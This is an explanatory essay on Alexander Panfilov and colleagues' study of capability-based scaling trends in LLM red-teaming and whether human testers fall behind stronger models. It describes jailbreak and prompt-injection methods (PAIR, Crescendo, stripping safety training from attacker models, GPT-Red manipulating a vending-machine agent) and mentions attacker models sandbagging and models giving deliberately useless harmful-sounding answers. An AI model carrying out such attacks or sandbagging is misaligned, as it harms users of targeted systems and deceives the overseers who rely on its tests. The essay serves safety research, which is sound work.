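# Alexander Panfilov's argument that human red-teamers fall behind as AI models grow stronger

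## What does Panfilov argue?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI model to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. People do much of this work, but Alexander Panfilov, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, argues that they will fall behind as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had large language models (LLMs) of varying ability try to talk other models into breaking their safety rules. The attacks tended to work when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable. Models improve every few months, while human testers stay about as capable as they were. Human testers may therefore fail against future models, and stronger models should do more of the testing. Each stronger model that anyone can download also raises the risk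 to systems already in use.

### The basic terms

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and many also add separate filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" for any protective measure against harm, and "jailbreaking" for writing prompts that get past safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. It defines red-teaming more broadly, as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, using various methods. Panfilov's argument is about jailbreaking and doesn't cover other kinds of red-teaming, such as testing for privacy leaks or dangerous medical errors.

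Before releasing a model, companies employ human testers who try to draw out unsafe answers, and the developers use the results to correct the model. One reason to employ people is that they have found things that programs missed. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had human testers attack defences that had held automated attacks to single-digit success rates. The humans succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests. They also recovered hazardous biology knowledge from models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove it. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because they could keep a conversation going while the automated attacks sent a single message (the humans' 537 successful jailbreaks took about five messages each).

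Panfilov and colleagues similarly credit human testers with inventing some tricks that automated methods do not produce and that work on many models. But manual testing is expensive, depends on the testers' creativity and does not scale. People also tend to miss the unnatural-looking inputs that an algorithm can find when it has access to a model's internals.

The automated attacks in the study imitate a human tester and have three parts, all of them language models. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the judge scores the answer and passes that feedback to the attacker, which tries again. A second judge, not involved in the attack, does the final scoring.

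The result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of a fixed number of attempts succeeds. The main results cover 50 requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker that succeeded only once on each of 30 requests, and never on the other 20, would score 60%. Counting a single success suits a worst-case test because a real attacker needs only one.

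The authors measure general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The capability gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. When the target is more capable than the attacker, they call it weak-to-strong red-teaming.

### Panfilov and his co-authors

Panfilov works at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko advise him. He writes on his website, "Roughly four days a week I am an AI doomer," and most of the papers he lists there are about breaking AI systems or their safeguards. One is about how a model can evade AI monitors. Another is about models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is useless. In a 2026 preprint, he and his colleagues used a coding agent to invent new attack algorithms.

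Panfilov, the first author, makes the argument about human testers with Paul Kassianik of the technology company Cisco, Andriushchenko, and Geiping. Andriushchenko also co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with many others.

### How strong are the claims?

Panfilov and colleagues make the claim about human testers several times, with varying strength. In the abstract, they write that fixed-capability attackers, such as humans, "may become ineffective against future models". In the caption of the first figure, they write that red-teaming by a fixed attacker such as a human "will inevitably become less effective" as targets improve. In the discussion, they say the widening gap "will make manual human red-teaming substantially harder".

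These are different claims, and different evidence would bear on each. "May become ineffective" is a tentative prediction of a drastic change, because an ineffective tester finds almost nothing. "Inevitably become less effective" is stated with certainty, but even a fall from 90% success to 85% over ten years would make it true. "Substantially harder" is about effort. A team that needs a month for what used to take an afternoon has a substantially harder job, but may still get it done. Only the abstract's version would give a company a reason to dismiss its human testers.

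"Inevitably" is also the hardest word to defend, because it assumes that the attacker doesn't improve. If only the target improves, the gap between them widens and the fitted curve gives a lower success rate. But Panfilov and his co-authors call humans "lifelong learners", who carry a newly discovered exploit over from one kind of harmful request to another. They also concede that their attacks do not exhaust what a human tester might try, and their forecast assumes that current automated attacks remain representative. The decline is inevitable only for a tester who never learns anything or picks up a better tool, so the abstract's "may" fits actual people better.

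In the discussion, though not in the abstract, the authors say they expect automated red-teaming to become "the key tool for future evaluations". They base this on the attackers' results. Averaged over all targets, success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score, so a developer can keep pace with better targets by switching to a better attacker. The authors do not say that people should stop red-teaming altogether, and they warn of two problems that grow with automation. A model may sandbag, or perform below its real ability in a test, and models may be poor overseers of other models.

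The claim about open models comes from the same gap, but here the attackers improve while the target, which a company has already deployed, stays the same. Anyone can download an open-weight model (the authors say "open-source"), remove its safety training with a little further training, and use it to attack other systems. The wording again varies. In the introduction, the authors write that more capable open models "will put existing LLM systems at risk". In the discussion, they write that deployed systems need retesting when a "substantially stronger" open model comes out. The second claim is much easier to accept, since retesting makes sense even to someone who doubts that the risk goes up with every release.

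### The advice, and a complication

Panfilov and his co-authors tell model providers that safety tuning (training a model to refuse harmful requests) is worthwhile. They say tests for hazardous capabilities should look beyond "hard science" to persuasive and psychological skills, because attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the science and engineering parts. Providers should also measure how good a model is at attacking other models before they release it, and recheck deployed systems when a substantially stronger open model comes out. The authors advise jailbreak researchers that an expensive judge inside the attack adds little, since the attacker's strength drives the success rate, and that they should expect automated red-teaming to matter most as manual work gets harder.

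Safety tuning complicates this argument. The authors write that "well-guarded models remain robust even against far stronger attackers". Three early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attackers well above their own level, and the authors treat them as outliers and exclude them from the general trend. So a model's robustness does not depend only on the capability gap, and a developer can add a good deal of protection by other means.

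This gives less reason for alarm about open models, because a heavily guarded system may resist several generations of stronger attackers, but it worsens the outlook for human testers. The authors write that human success would fall even sooner than they forecast if future models adopt safeguards as strong as those of the early Llama releases.

### From "laws" to "trends"

The first version of the paper went online on 26 May 2025. It covered two attack methods, 27 models and more than 500 attacker-target pairs, and the authors called the resulting formula a "scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a consistent relationship that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data or the computing power behind it. A workshop at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted this version in July.

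For ICLR 2026, another of the field's main conferences, the authors expanded the study to more than 600 pairs and renamed the paper *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. The "jailbreaking scaling law" of the first abstract became a "jailbreaking scaling curve". A trend or curve is a weaker claim than a law, which seems right for a relation with known outliers. The sentence giving the conclusions about humans, open models and persuasion stayed the same word for word.

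### "No harm yet"

Panfilov (2025) presented *Red-Teaming Scaling Laws & ASIDE* at Google's ML Red Team Seminar on 23 June 2025. (ASIDE is a separate project on helping models tell instructions from data.) On his first slide after the titles, he gave a common criticism of concern about jailbreaks, "No harm yet caused, all info is online anyway", and the common response, "Jailbreaking is a future problem". The response is that future models will be more capable and act more on their own, so jailbreaking one could cause economic or even existential harm.

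So he accepts the premise, and in the paper he and his co-authors also call any real-world harm from jailbroken models "rather limited". As an example of what may come, they cite a robot dog controlled by a language model, which other researchers jailbroke with an automated attack.

On the next slide, Panfilov contrasts two situations. In "what happens now", a person gets round a model with clever prompting. In "what we care about", a weaker attacker targets artificial general intelligence (AGI). He then asks whether anyone could jailbreak an AGI without access to its internals. For the seminar, he forecast that manual red-teaming "would fall behind" once models surpass humans in general capability, a condition the abstract leaves out.

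His reply to the objection is in slight tension with his forecast. If jailbreaks matter because future models will be dangerous, but those models will also resist most human attackers, then the threat Panfilov starts from, a person misusing a chatbot through clever prompting, shrinks as models become more dangerous. The main remaining threat is a person who attacks with the help of a strong model. The claim about open models is therefore more important to his argument than its place at the end of the advice to providers would suggest.

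The outcome could also depend on timing, since models might become dangerous before they become hard to fool. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, raised this in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk he gave when OpenAI's o1 model was new. He asked whether the first models able to do serious large-scale harm would still be "stupid enough" to fall for the relatively simple jailbreaks of the time, and thought the answer "far from obvious". Panfilov's curve relates attack success to a gap in capability, not to when dangerous models will arrive, so it is not enough by itself to answer Gleave's question.

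### Could models become impossible to jailbreak?

Panfilov and colleagues write in their introduction that some people "foresee a future where AI systems become impossible to jailbreak". They cite *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They call such predictions "maximalist" and object that the scenario offers no empirical evidence for them. They do see a trend towards models that resist jailbreaks, because safeguards are getting stronger and smarter models are better at following safety guidelines and working out what a user wants.

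But the authors limit this to "human-like black-box red-teaming", meaning attacks by ordinary prompting from someone who sees only the target's replies. Their curve also can't support the word "impossible", because it is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out towards zero without reaching it. At most, it predicts that successful attacks become rare.

"Impossible" is also stronger than the scenario's wording in its entries for July and August 2027. In July a fictional company releases a model that is "extremely robust to jailbreaks", so terrorists cannot make much use of it while it runs on the company's servers. In August the company assures the US president that the jailbreaks typical of earlier models "have been hammered out", though it has an obvious incentive to say so. Before the July release, an outside evaluator retrained the same model on public data about biological weapons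 and found it frighteningly good at instructing amateurs. In the scenario, resistance to clever prompts does not protect against someone who can retrain the model. Panfilov and his co-authors relied on the same weakness when they stripped the safety training from the models they used as attackers.

By mid-2026 the question had become political. During a dispute that June over whether Anthropic's newest models could return to the market, Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted the judgement in a news report that "perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible". He also noted Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for its Claude Mythos model. Both statements are compatible with a curve that falls towards zero but never reaches it.

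## How does the study get from models attacking models to a forecast about people?

Panfilov and his co-authors measured how often language models of varying ability jailbreak one another, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the capability gap between attacker and target. They tested no people. For the human forecast, they assumed an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8% and read the result off the curve. The experiments behind the curve are large and fairly careful. The forecast about people is much weaker, mostly because of that assumed score and the way the curve treats scores near 100%.

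### The experiment

In the 2026 version, Panfilov and colleagues set 22 attackers against 29 targets, which makes 638 possible pairs. The attackers are open-weight models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen families, with MMLU-Pro scores ranging from 15% to 62%. The targets include the original, safety-trained versions of these models and several closed models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

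Safety-trained models usually refuse to take part in red-teaming, so an attacker could fail simply by refusing. Panfilov and his co-authors "unlocked" every attacker with a little extra training to remove refusals. As a side effect, some unlocked models answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get an answer out of the target. Further training on ordinary instructions reduced this problem. The procedure changed no model's MMLU-Pro score by more than four percentage points.

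The attacks imitate human jailbreakers. In PAIR, the attacker sends a single message per attempt and keeps rewriting it using the judge's feedback. In Crescendo, the attacker steers a conversation gradually towards the harmful request and backs up whenever the target refuses. The 50 requests are the first in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The score for each pair of models is the highest success rate that any attack achieved.

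Models are convenient stand-ins for people because attacker and target can be given the same exam, which allows a controlled comparison that human studies can't offer. Panfilov and colleagues also cite evidence that the most capable model attackers perform about as well as experienced human testers. That makes it reasonable to use models in place of people to measure how easily a model can be broken today. But the forecast also assumes that a person's success depends on the gap between their exam score and the target's, as a model's does, and the evidence doesn't establish that.

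### Stronger attackers and tougher targets

Ranking the attackers by exam score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by average success. The rank correlation is above 0.84, where 1 would mean identical orders.

Panfilov and colleagues scored each target by the highest success rate any attacker reached against it, since one strong attacker is enough to break into an application. This worst-case rate fell gradually as the target's exam score approached the strongest attacker's, then rapidly once the target was ahead. In the 2026 version, they report that an S-shaped curve accounts for 83% of the variation between targets (an R² of 0.83) after excluding four early Llama models as outliers. The trend recurred on ClearHarm, a second set of harmful requests, so it isn't specific to the 50 requests from HarmBench.

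When the attacker was very far behind the target, with a gap below −3.5 on the study's scale, success never exceeded 20%. Some of these low success rates may come from attackers that struggled to write a usable message at all, a problem a professional human tester is unlikely to have. Against a target that scores 90%, an attacker is that far behind only if it scores about 21% or less, on an exam where guessing earns about 10%. Only four of the 22 attackers score so low. The smallest models often produced incoherent or repetitive text after unlocking, which the researchers corrected by hand. The researchers also counted an attempt as a failure if the attacker didn't put its message in the required format.

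### From exam scores to a curve

The study's measure of the gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 1 for a model that scores 50% and 19 for a model that scores 95%. The gap is zero when the attacker and target have equal scores, and negative when the target scores higher.

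For each target, the authors applied the same transformation to the attack success rate and fitted a straight line:

logit(success) = k × gap + b.

The straight line becomes the S-curve when its values are converted back into percentages, and k sets how steep the curve is. The forecast uses k = 1.73, so each time the target's ratio of right to wrong answers doubles, the attacker's odds of success fall by a factor of about 3.3.

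Safety tuning affects the number b, which moves the curve sideways. Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B descend from the same base model and have nearly the same exam score (22% and 21%). But when Panfilov and colleagues fit each target separately, an attacker exactly as capable as the target succeeds on about 54% of requests against Vicuna and about 2% against Llama 2. The Llama 2 line fits badly, so the 2% is rough. Still, such a large difference between such similar models has to come mainly from how their developers trained them afterwards.

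The four outliers are the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Leaving them out is fair, since MMLU-Pro is a poor guide to how well they resist attack, but the general trend then omits some of the best-defended models in the study. Even among the 23 targets that remained in the first version, an equally capable attacker's predicted success ranges from 18% (against Llama 3.2 1B) to 95% (against Qwen 2.5 32B). Nobody knows which of these targets a future model will resemble, so the forecast uses the median.

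### The forecast, worked through

The human's assumed score of 89.8% means 8.8 right answers for each wrong one, which is a logit of about 2.18. A target that scores 95% has a logit of 2.94, so the gap is −0.77. For a target that scores 99%, the gap is −2.42.

The published parameters are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, and unfortunately b could mean two things. In the appendix formula it is an intercept, the height of the line where the gap is zero. It could also be the gap at which the attacker succeeds half the time, in which case the formula is logit(success) = k × (gap − b). The two readings give very different forecasts:

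| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Human success if b is the 50% gap | Human success if b is an intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.8% | 0 | 80% | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 51% | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 6% | 0.7% |

The README for the code that Panfilov and colleagues released covers unlocking, attacks and exam scoring. It lists no script for the forecast about people, so it doesn't show how the study made that forecast.

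The target-by-target results in the first version, which used k = 1.5 and b = −0.7, strongly favour the 50% reading. Only four of its 23 retained targets have a negative intercept, so −0.7 can't be the median intercept, which is about +1.2. The median gap at 50% success is −0.74, close to the published b. The paper also describes an attacker as "highly effective" while it matches or exceeds the target, which fits a success rate of 80% much better than 31%. This doesn't settle the question, but the first column of forecasts is probably the intended one.

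On that reading, the forecast is milder than the abstract's warning that human testers "may become ineffective". A human attacker would still succeed on about half of the requests against a model that scores 95%. The success rate would fall below 10% only when the target gets nearly everything right.

### Who scores 89.8%?

Panfilov and colleagues give no source for the human score. It matches an estimate of expert performance in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, the older and easier exam that MMLU-Pro built on. For subjects whose questions came from real exams with known results, such as the US medical licensing exams, the estimate is based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile. For the other subjects, it is an educated guess.

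So the 89.8% represents a group of top specialists, such as a doctor, a lawyer and a physicist, each answering only the questions in their own field, rather than any one person. It also comes from a different exam from the one in the study. Ordinary people whom the MMLU researchers recruited online scored 34.5%.

The choice of human score matters a lot. Suppose the target scores 89.8%. The formula (on the 50% reading) gives the committee an 80% chance of success, a person who scores 80% about even odds, and the 34.5% scorer about 3%. If the last figure were right, most people would already be useless as attackers, and the forecast would already have come true. More likely, exam knowledge is a bad proxy for a person's skill at jailbreaking, since someone can be very good at persuading a model and know no organic chemistry.

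Panfilov and his co-authors concede a version of this point about models. They write that their framework may not capture the improvement if training can turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker without raising its exam score. Human testers specialise in the same way, improving at attacks without gaining general ability.

### Beyond the range of the data

The strongest attacker in the study scored 62%, far below the imaginary human. On the logit scale, the human is above that attacker by about three quarters of the distance between the weakest and strongest attackers. The gaps in the forecast, such as −0.77, occur in the data, but between much less capable models. The forecast assumes that only the gap matters, so an attacker at 90% facing a target at 95% does as well as one at 43% facing a target at 62%.

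The targets most similar to the models in the forecast give some reason to doubt this. In the first version's fits, which the 2026 version reprints unchanged, R² is 0.29 for o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, against about 0.8 for most of the Qwen models. This may be partly because every attacker was weaker than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leaves a narrower range of results for a line to explain. But the lines for these two targets are also flatter than the median. If o3's line held for future models, the human would succeed on 15% of requests against a target at 99%, instead of 6%.

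The models' exam scores were also not all measured the same way. Panfilov and his coauthors tested the open models without letting them reason step by step, but took the closed models' scores from the developers or from vals.ai, a benchmarking site. Step-by-step reasoning tends to raise scores on this kind of exam, so the study probably exaggerates how far the open attackers were behind the closed targets. The median line should be less affected, because most of its targets are open models tested under the same conditions as the attackers.

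Repeating the experiment today could test attackers that score much closer to the imaginary human. The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B*, a downloadable model from a Korean company, lists MMLU-Pro scores of 86.2% for that model and 85.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scoring methods may differ from the study's, but researchers could use an unlocked model at that level to check whether the curve still holds for attackers near 90%, though not whether people behave like models.

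### The choice of scale

Much of the predicted decline depends on measuring the gap in logits. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions of the gap. Subtracting one score from the other fitted somewhat worse than logits. The logarithm of the ratio of the scores fitted marginally better, with an average R² of 0.62 against 0.60 for logits.

The choice between logits and the score ratio makes little difference for the existing data but a large difference for the human forecast. On the ratio scale, the gap between the human, at 89.8%, and a target with a perfect score is only −0.11, the same as between an attacker at 62% and a target at 69%. A forecast on that scale would show human success falling slightly and then levelling off, however good the models became.

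Panfilov and his co-authors have a sensible reason to prefer logits. They argue that going from 89% to 99% may be a bigger achievement than going from 20% to 30%. They expect logits to prove the better measure once more models score near the top, and they attribute the near-tie to the lack of such models in their data. But this is a judgement about what exam scores mean, and their data can't yet confirm it, so someone who accepts every measurement in the study could still reject the steep fall.

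### When the exam runs out

The logit scale also stretches differences most at the top. Going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions can shift the forecast a lot.

By spring 2026 the best model had reached the imaginary human's score. According to Price Per Token's *MMLU-Pro* (2026), a leaderboard that republishes data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led on 3 April with 89.8%, and the next two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, were less than a percentage point behind. If the formula is taken literally, the human and the best model on that list are equals, and human success is about 80%.

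The exam may not be able to measure much more progress. If 5% of its questions had wrong answer keys, even a perfect model would score about 95%, and the formula would never predict human success below about 51%. With 2% of questions faulty, that minimum would be about 17%. Such error rates are realistic for popular tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found rates of invalid questions ranging from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The report gives no rate for MMLU-Pro.

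Human testers could keep falling behind even after the curve reaches a floor of this kind, because models could become harder to fool while their exam scores stayed the same. To forecast anything about models much more capable than today's, Panfilov's method needs a harder measure of capability and a new estimate of how people score on it.

### Answers that only sound harmful

Correcting one known source of error would instead strengthen Panfilov's case. In their paper on "strategic dishonesty", he and his colleagues describe models giving answers that sound dangerous but are useless. A judge that goes by how harmful an answer looks will count these as successful jailbreaks, so measured success comes out too high.

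The scoring rule magnifies such mistakes, because one apparent success in 25 attempts is enough. If the judge wrongly passed just 2% of attempts, and the errors were independent, an attacker that never got anything useful would still score about 40%. Real errors probably cluster on particular requests, which would reduce the inflation.

The effect on the curve depends on which targets give fake answers. If all of them did so equally often, the whole curve would be somewhat too high. But to fake an answer convincingly, a model has to know enough to sound right while leaving out or corrupting what matters. If stronger targets are better at this, the study overstates attack success most for them, and true success falls faster with capability than the published curve suggests.

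## Have human testers fallen behind, and should stronger models take over?

Panfilov's forecast holds the human attacker's skill fixed while the targets improve, but real testers learn, copy each other and use AI tools. Panfilov and colleagues concede that testers learn. They also note that attack models trained against one target often do badly against newer ones, so humans may still be better at applying what they learned from one target to the next.

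*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. One participant wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine of the models. An exam score would hardly have predicted that participant's success. Against two of the models, successes rose sharply at about the time people found templates that worked widely.

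AI tools weaken the forecast more than learning does. If a tester can get a strong model to write the attacks, what matters is the gap between that model and the target, and the tester's own exam score hardly matters. The argument then becomes a claim about access to strong models. A tester inside an AI company can attack a new model with one that is just as capable, while an outsider has to use an open-weight model or manage to get a closed one to help.

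In 2025, it was quite easy to persuade a closed model to help attack other models. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), an experienced red-teamer persuaded a Claude model to act as an attacker, and the same conversation then persuaded most of the other commercial models tested. The best of these attackers, Claude Sonnet 3.7, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, matching expert humans.

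Panfilov and his co-authors cite this study for their statement that the best model attackers perform as well as experienced testers. But the models matched the testers on the easier of the study's two main targets. Against the more robust Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model attacker reached 60.5%, and the model attackers as a group did worse than the best of the other methods. Strategies written by human red-teamers also helped the model attackers more against Sonnet 3.5 than against GPT-4o, which is some evidence against the idea that people have less to contribute as targets get tougher.

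### GPT-Red: 84% against 13%

The best evidence that people have fallen behind came a year later. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained only to attack other models. GPT-Red practised against a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still finishing their task. The training used computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs (the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product).

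OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers at indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in scenarios from an internal copy of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human testers found one in 13%.

The human figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say who the people were, how long they had or how many attempts each side made. If the 13% comes from the public competition, it probably understates what people can do, because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave and received fewer attempts than any other model. The competitors also didn't know which model they were attacking and could switch to another at any time. Against Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest success rate per attempt of all 13 models, people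 still found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. GPT-Red, by contrast, was trained entirely by attacking models, probably including close relatives of GPT-5.1.

Still, only a very large correction would close a gap of 84 to 13, so GPT-Red is very likely the better attacker at this task. It can also work outside the lab. After practising on a simulation, it got a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

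This supports Panfilov's advice better than it supports his explanation. OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, and it did better than GPT-5.5 did when told to attack. So GPT-Red's advantage seems to come largely from practice at attacking, which the capability-gap framework may miss, as Panfilov and his co-authors concede. Prompt injection also differs from jailbreaking, because the attacker has to get an agent to obey a stranger's instructions, which may look harmless. Skill at one may not carry over fully to the other.

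OpenAI also says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, which imitates the target's own reasoning. But Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy of the same name among the 27 that human competitors used, and it had the highest success rate. OpenAI's setting was slightly different, but people seem to have had much the same idea.

### Where people still succeed

Nine months before GPT-Red, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that people outperformed an automated search at attacking AI defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their methods to each defence, they achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively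 succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

The 100% score is collective. It means that at least one person in a crowd of 500 found a way through each time, so it doesn't describe a typical tester. But a crowd is a fair model of the threat to a public product, since only one attacker has to succeed. The automated opponent was also much weaker than GPT-Red. It was a search program that kept the most promising prompts and used a language model to vary them. The two results are therefore compatible, because the program that lost to a crowd in 2025 was fairly cheap, while the trained attacker that beat people in 2026 was very expensive.

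Other competitions also give little sign that people are running out of ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a large red-teaming study of AI agents, reports attack success near 100% across many models and situations. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, but no model resisted every attack. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, whereas they would have slowed if people had been using up a small stock of weaknesses.

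AI companies also keep paying for human attacks. Gray Swan repeated its competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Reflection and other leading developers are now sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in real products.

Competitions show whether somebody can break a model, but not how much work it takes an expert. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) gave figures from his team at the UK AI Security Institute, which looks for universal jailbreaks. The team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The time rose roughly fortyfold, but the 10 minutes was partly luck, because a public attack the team already knew happened to work. Even so, the team had broken every model it had tried.

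The effort seems to have grown again since then. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said on a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that his team takes "order of weeks" to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models. The two teams may work differently, so these figures don't form a proper trend. They also aren't purely human hours, because expert teams use automation too, and the UK institute has developed its own automated attack. But the figures fit the mildest claim Panfilov and his co-authors make, that manual testing will become "substantially harder". For the best-defended models, that has already happened, though the experts are still effective.

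### Is capability what protects a model?

Panfilov expects testing to get harder because models are becoming more capable. Davies thinks the main cause is the money and effort that companies put into safeguards. His best evidence comes from a single model, which his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the thirtyfold difference, which Davies attributes to the company's extra work on biological safeguards.

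He also showed that scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (an R² of 0.097). Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success. The square of that correlation is 0.096, so the two figures probably come from the same data and shouldn't count as independent findings.

With only 13 models, a correlation of −0.31 is also consistent with a fairly strong relationship, or with none. All 13 were fairly recent, whereas Panfilov's targets included very weak models, which makes an effect of capability much easier to see. Within the Claude family, the more capable models did resist better. Attempts succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Capability probably helps when models have had similar safety training, but the differences between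 companies are much larger.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a sharper test, in which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) ran the same 1,500 attacks against leading models from four companies in July 2026. Each attack was a fixed combination of known techniques from a pool of 67, taken mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. No person chatted with the models, and no attacking model adjusted its prompts after refusals. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

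| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

All four targets faced the same attacks, so differences between attackers can't explain the results. The targets' exam scores don't seem to explain them either. If they did, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have been among the hardest to break, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier model in the same series, led the MMLU-Pro ranking in April 2026. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood every attack. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in its predecessor, Grok 4.3, although Grok 4.5 no longer had the gaps that the expert had found in biology.

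FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which can include monitors that read the model's reasoning. Earlier FAR.AI research had found that making a model larger does little by itself to make it more robust. The early Llama models, which Panfilov and his co-authors left out of their trend, therefore look less like exceptions and may be a better guide to the best-defended models of 2026 than the median target in the forecast.

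The zeros in the table don't prove that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are secure. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which tend to work better against robust targets, and their automated scoring missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised. The leaderboard also doesn't compare weak attackers with strong ones, so it doesn't test Panfilov's other main finding, that more capable models make better attackers.

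About 6% of the random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas that random search had found, but did so far more efficiently, and the expert's attacks were more likely to work in several areas at once. Gleave thinks people are still better than a simple search at judging whether a successful attack reflects a pattern that will generalise or was just luck. Against the two strongest models, though, the expert's skill made no visible difference.

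Gleave mostly believed for a decade that attackers would win, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now seem to be ahead, at least when an attacker wants detailed help with something harmful over many messages. Such an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without triggering any filter or monitor. Gleave is less hopeful about requests that also have legitimate uses, such as finding flaws in software, because a company can't refuse them all.

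If he is right, human testers will succeed less often over time against some companies' models, much as Panfilov predicts. But the decline will depend on who built the model and what they chose to protect, so forecasts based on exam scores will often be wrong about particular models.

### Should models do more of the testing?

The case for automation holds even if human testers remain useful, because they can't produce enough examples to train a model on. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Companies that can find and fix weaknesses this way before release should do so.

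But the 0.05% figure measures only attacks by the attacker that helped train the model, so it is weak evidence about attackers with different habits. According to *The Machine That Breaks Machines*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red is weaker at long, multi-step attacks and at instructions hidden in images. The human testers in the 2024 study by Li and colleagues did very well in long conversations. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

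A lack of variety is an old problem with automated attackers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* noted that such attackers often repeated known attacks or came up with new ones that didn't work. GPT-Red's training encourages variety, because an attack stops earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it, but it can't guarantee that GPT-Red will find every kind of weakness that a person would.

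Panfilov and his co-authors name two further drawbacks, sandbagging and refusal. An attacking model that sandbags, or deliberately holds back, makes its target look safer than it is, and testers may see only a low success rate. Refusal can have a similar effect. Kritz and colleagues found that some of their attacking models agreed to help and then refused partway through. Testers can check for both problems by including targets with known weaknesses and seeing whether the attacker finds them.

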